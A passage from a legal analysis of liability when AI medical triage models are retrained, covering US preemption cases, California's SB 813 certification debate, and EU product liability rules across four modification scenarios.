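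The hardest case is a version that passes every test in the plan but has a fault the company knew about. Suppose engineers noticed that version 2 often missed heart attacks in patients who spoke little English, a group the plan didn't mention, and the company released it anyway. The company would say that a state-law duty to hold back the update adds to the federal requirements. The patient would reply that the plan allowed the release but didn't require it, and that the FDA never considered this version or this fault. Her argument seems better, since *Riegel* relied on the FDA's approval of the particular design. But a court might see the approved plan as part of that design.

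A plan could also give companies with 510(k) clearance a new argument for blocking claims. *Lohr* rested largely on the lack of specific federal requirements, and a plan may set exact limits for a particular device. The argument is a weak basis for blocking every claim about an updated version, because the original device still reached the market by comparison with an older product. It might succeed against a claim that directly contradicts one of the plan's limits.

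A manufacturer can be shielded from liability for keeping an old version after a better one is approved. In *Blunt v. Medtronic* (2009), the Wisconsin Supreme Court blocked claims over a defibrillator that the manufacturer had continued to sell after the FDA approved an improved version, because the original approval was still in force. A company with premarket approval for an AI model could use similar reasoning if a patient claimed it should have replaced the old version sooner. This defense would be harder to make in the EU, where a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a safety update.

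### California's abandoned certification defence

In 2025, California considered Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813, which would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A defendant could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened, unless the claim concerned intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that this would protect deployers and users as well as developers, even if they had been negligent.

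Retraining mattered because each certifier's plan had to specify "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification". Suppose a certifier required renewal only if overall accuracy fell by two percentage points. If a new version lost one point overall but ten points among patients over 85, its certificate would stay valid, and an injured patient could lose her claim even though nobody outside the company had tested that version.

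Supporters argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency and give developers clearer rules. The defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. It could also have encouraged them to get retrained models reassessed, because a company would lose its protection if its certificate lapsed. But this rule could have discouraged useful repairs, since a company might postpone retraining if the new version would be unprotected until the certifier examined it.

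The committee objected that companies would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, and doubted that any certification process could foresee all the risks of systems that keep learning. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

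Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued that the defence was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. This is the most convincing objection. A company with a strong certificate can show it to the jury, and a patient can show that the certificate was weak or covered a different version. *Riegel* gives some manufacturers similar protection, but only after the FDA has examined the device in detail, and the manufacturer can't choose a more lenient regulator.

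In 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, unless evidence showed otherwise. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was later dropped too. A June 2026 version still required a new state commission to develop criteria for deciding whether a system needed periodic reassessment after deployment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law has neither that provision nor any threshold for updates.

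GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the law on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, though developers don't have to use them. In a harm case, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The law doesn't make a company liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

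Courts will have to decide how far an audit of version 1 is evidence about version 2. The law defines a covered audit as one of internal controls, processes or systems, so it may be better evidence about how the company works than about a particular model. An audit of the triage company's retraining process would be useful evidence if the company followed the same process for version 2, but poor evidence that version 2 recognises heart attacks in elderly women.

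### Four ways the triage model could change

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if retraining led to the patient's injury. The duties are those in the AI Act from August 2028.

| Who makes the change | Who holds the duties | Who is likely liable | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage company retrains the model | The triage company | The triage company; also the hospital if its staff were negligent | How far a US change plan blocks state claims |
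| The hospital fine-tunes the model | The hospital if the modification is substantial; otherwise the triage company remains the provider | The hospital; also the triage company if it consented or the defect was already there | What counts as consent, and whether the hospital counts as a manufacturer |
| A supplier replaces the underlying language model | The triage company for the product; the supplier for its own model | The triage company; also the supplier if its new model is defective | Whether accepting automatic updates is enough to show consent |
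| An outsider retrains openly released weights | Whoever supplies the result as a triage product, or the hospital that puts it to that use | The same company or hospital; possibly the outsider | When a free release counts as commercial activity |

When the company retrains its own model, the main difficulty is often showing that retraining made a difference. Suppose that among 400 emergencies in patients aged 85 or over, version 1 missed 60 and version 2 missed 70, including 50 that both missed. Only 20 of version 2's 70 errors were new, so a patient who knew only that version 2 had missed her heart attack would have about a 29% chance of being right that version 1 would have caught it. If the company has kept version 1, running it on her data will show whether it would have done so. She would also need medical evidence that faster treatment would have prevented the damage. Under the EU directive,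 she doesn't have to show that version 2 was worse than version 1 if version 2 was unacceptably unsafe anyway.

When the hospital fine-tunes the model, it might not count as a manufacturer if the company still has control, because the directive applies that rule only to modifications made outside the original manufacturer's control. If the company offered a fine-tuning tool and encouraged hospitals to use it, the patient could argue that the company consented to the change and therefore still had control. Under a recital in the directive, making it technically possible to connect other software isn't consent in itself, but the recital doesn't mention training. Even without consent, the company might keep control because it can still send updates.

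The hospital could also argue that it isn't a manufacturer because it treats patients and doesn't sell software. A public hospital could argue that it doesn't act commercially. The patient could still sue the hospital for negligence under national law. In the US, she would probably sue it for malpractice or negligence, because courts there usually treat hospitals as service providers rather than sellers of products. The company would argue that the hospital had substantially altered its product, which is a stronger argument if the company couldn't have foreseen the change.

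When a supplier replaces the language model, the patient doesn't have to find out which part of the product failed. Under the EU directive, the triage company is liable for defective components that it integrated or agreed to, and it can try to recover the money from the supplier. The supplier may answer that its model worked as described and that the triage company used it for a task it was never designed for. In the United States, a component supplier is usually liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. If a contract lets the supplier change the model without notice, and this counts as consent to every future update, the triage company is responsible for versions it has never tested.

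Responsibility is hardest to trace when a model's weights are openly released. Suppose a developer publishes a language model, a volunteer fine-tunes it to rank emergency patients and posts the result for free, and a small hospital installs it. The EU directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a patient harmed by the model probably can't use the directive against the volunteer. The original developer may also be outside the directive, or may be able to show that its model wasn't defective when published. That argument is weaker if the model was already unsafe for any medical use and the developer promoted it to hospitals. The hospital is the most likely defendant, because it chose to use the model on patients.

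If a company sold the volunteer's model as part of a paid triage product, it would be the manufacturer of the whole product and liable for the defective weights. It might have nobody to recover the compensation from. A licence that disclaims all liability wouldn't protect the company from the patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to it. Article 25(4) also gives the company little practical help. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the duty to make a written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It therefore seems to require an agreement between the company and the original developer, who may not know that the company exists.
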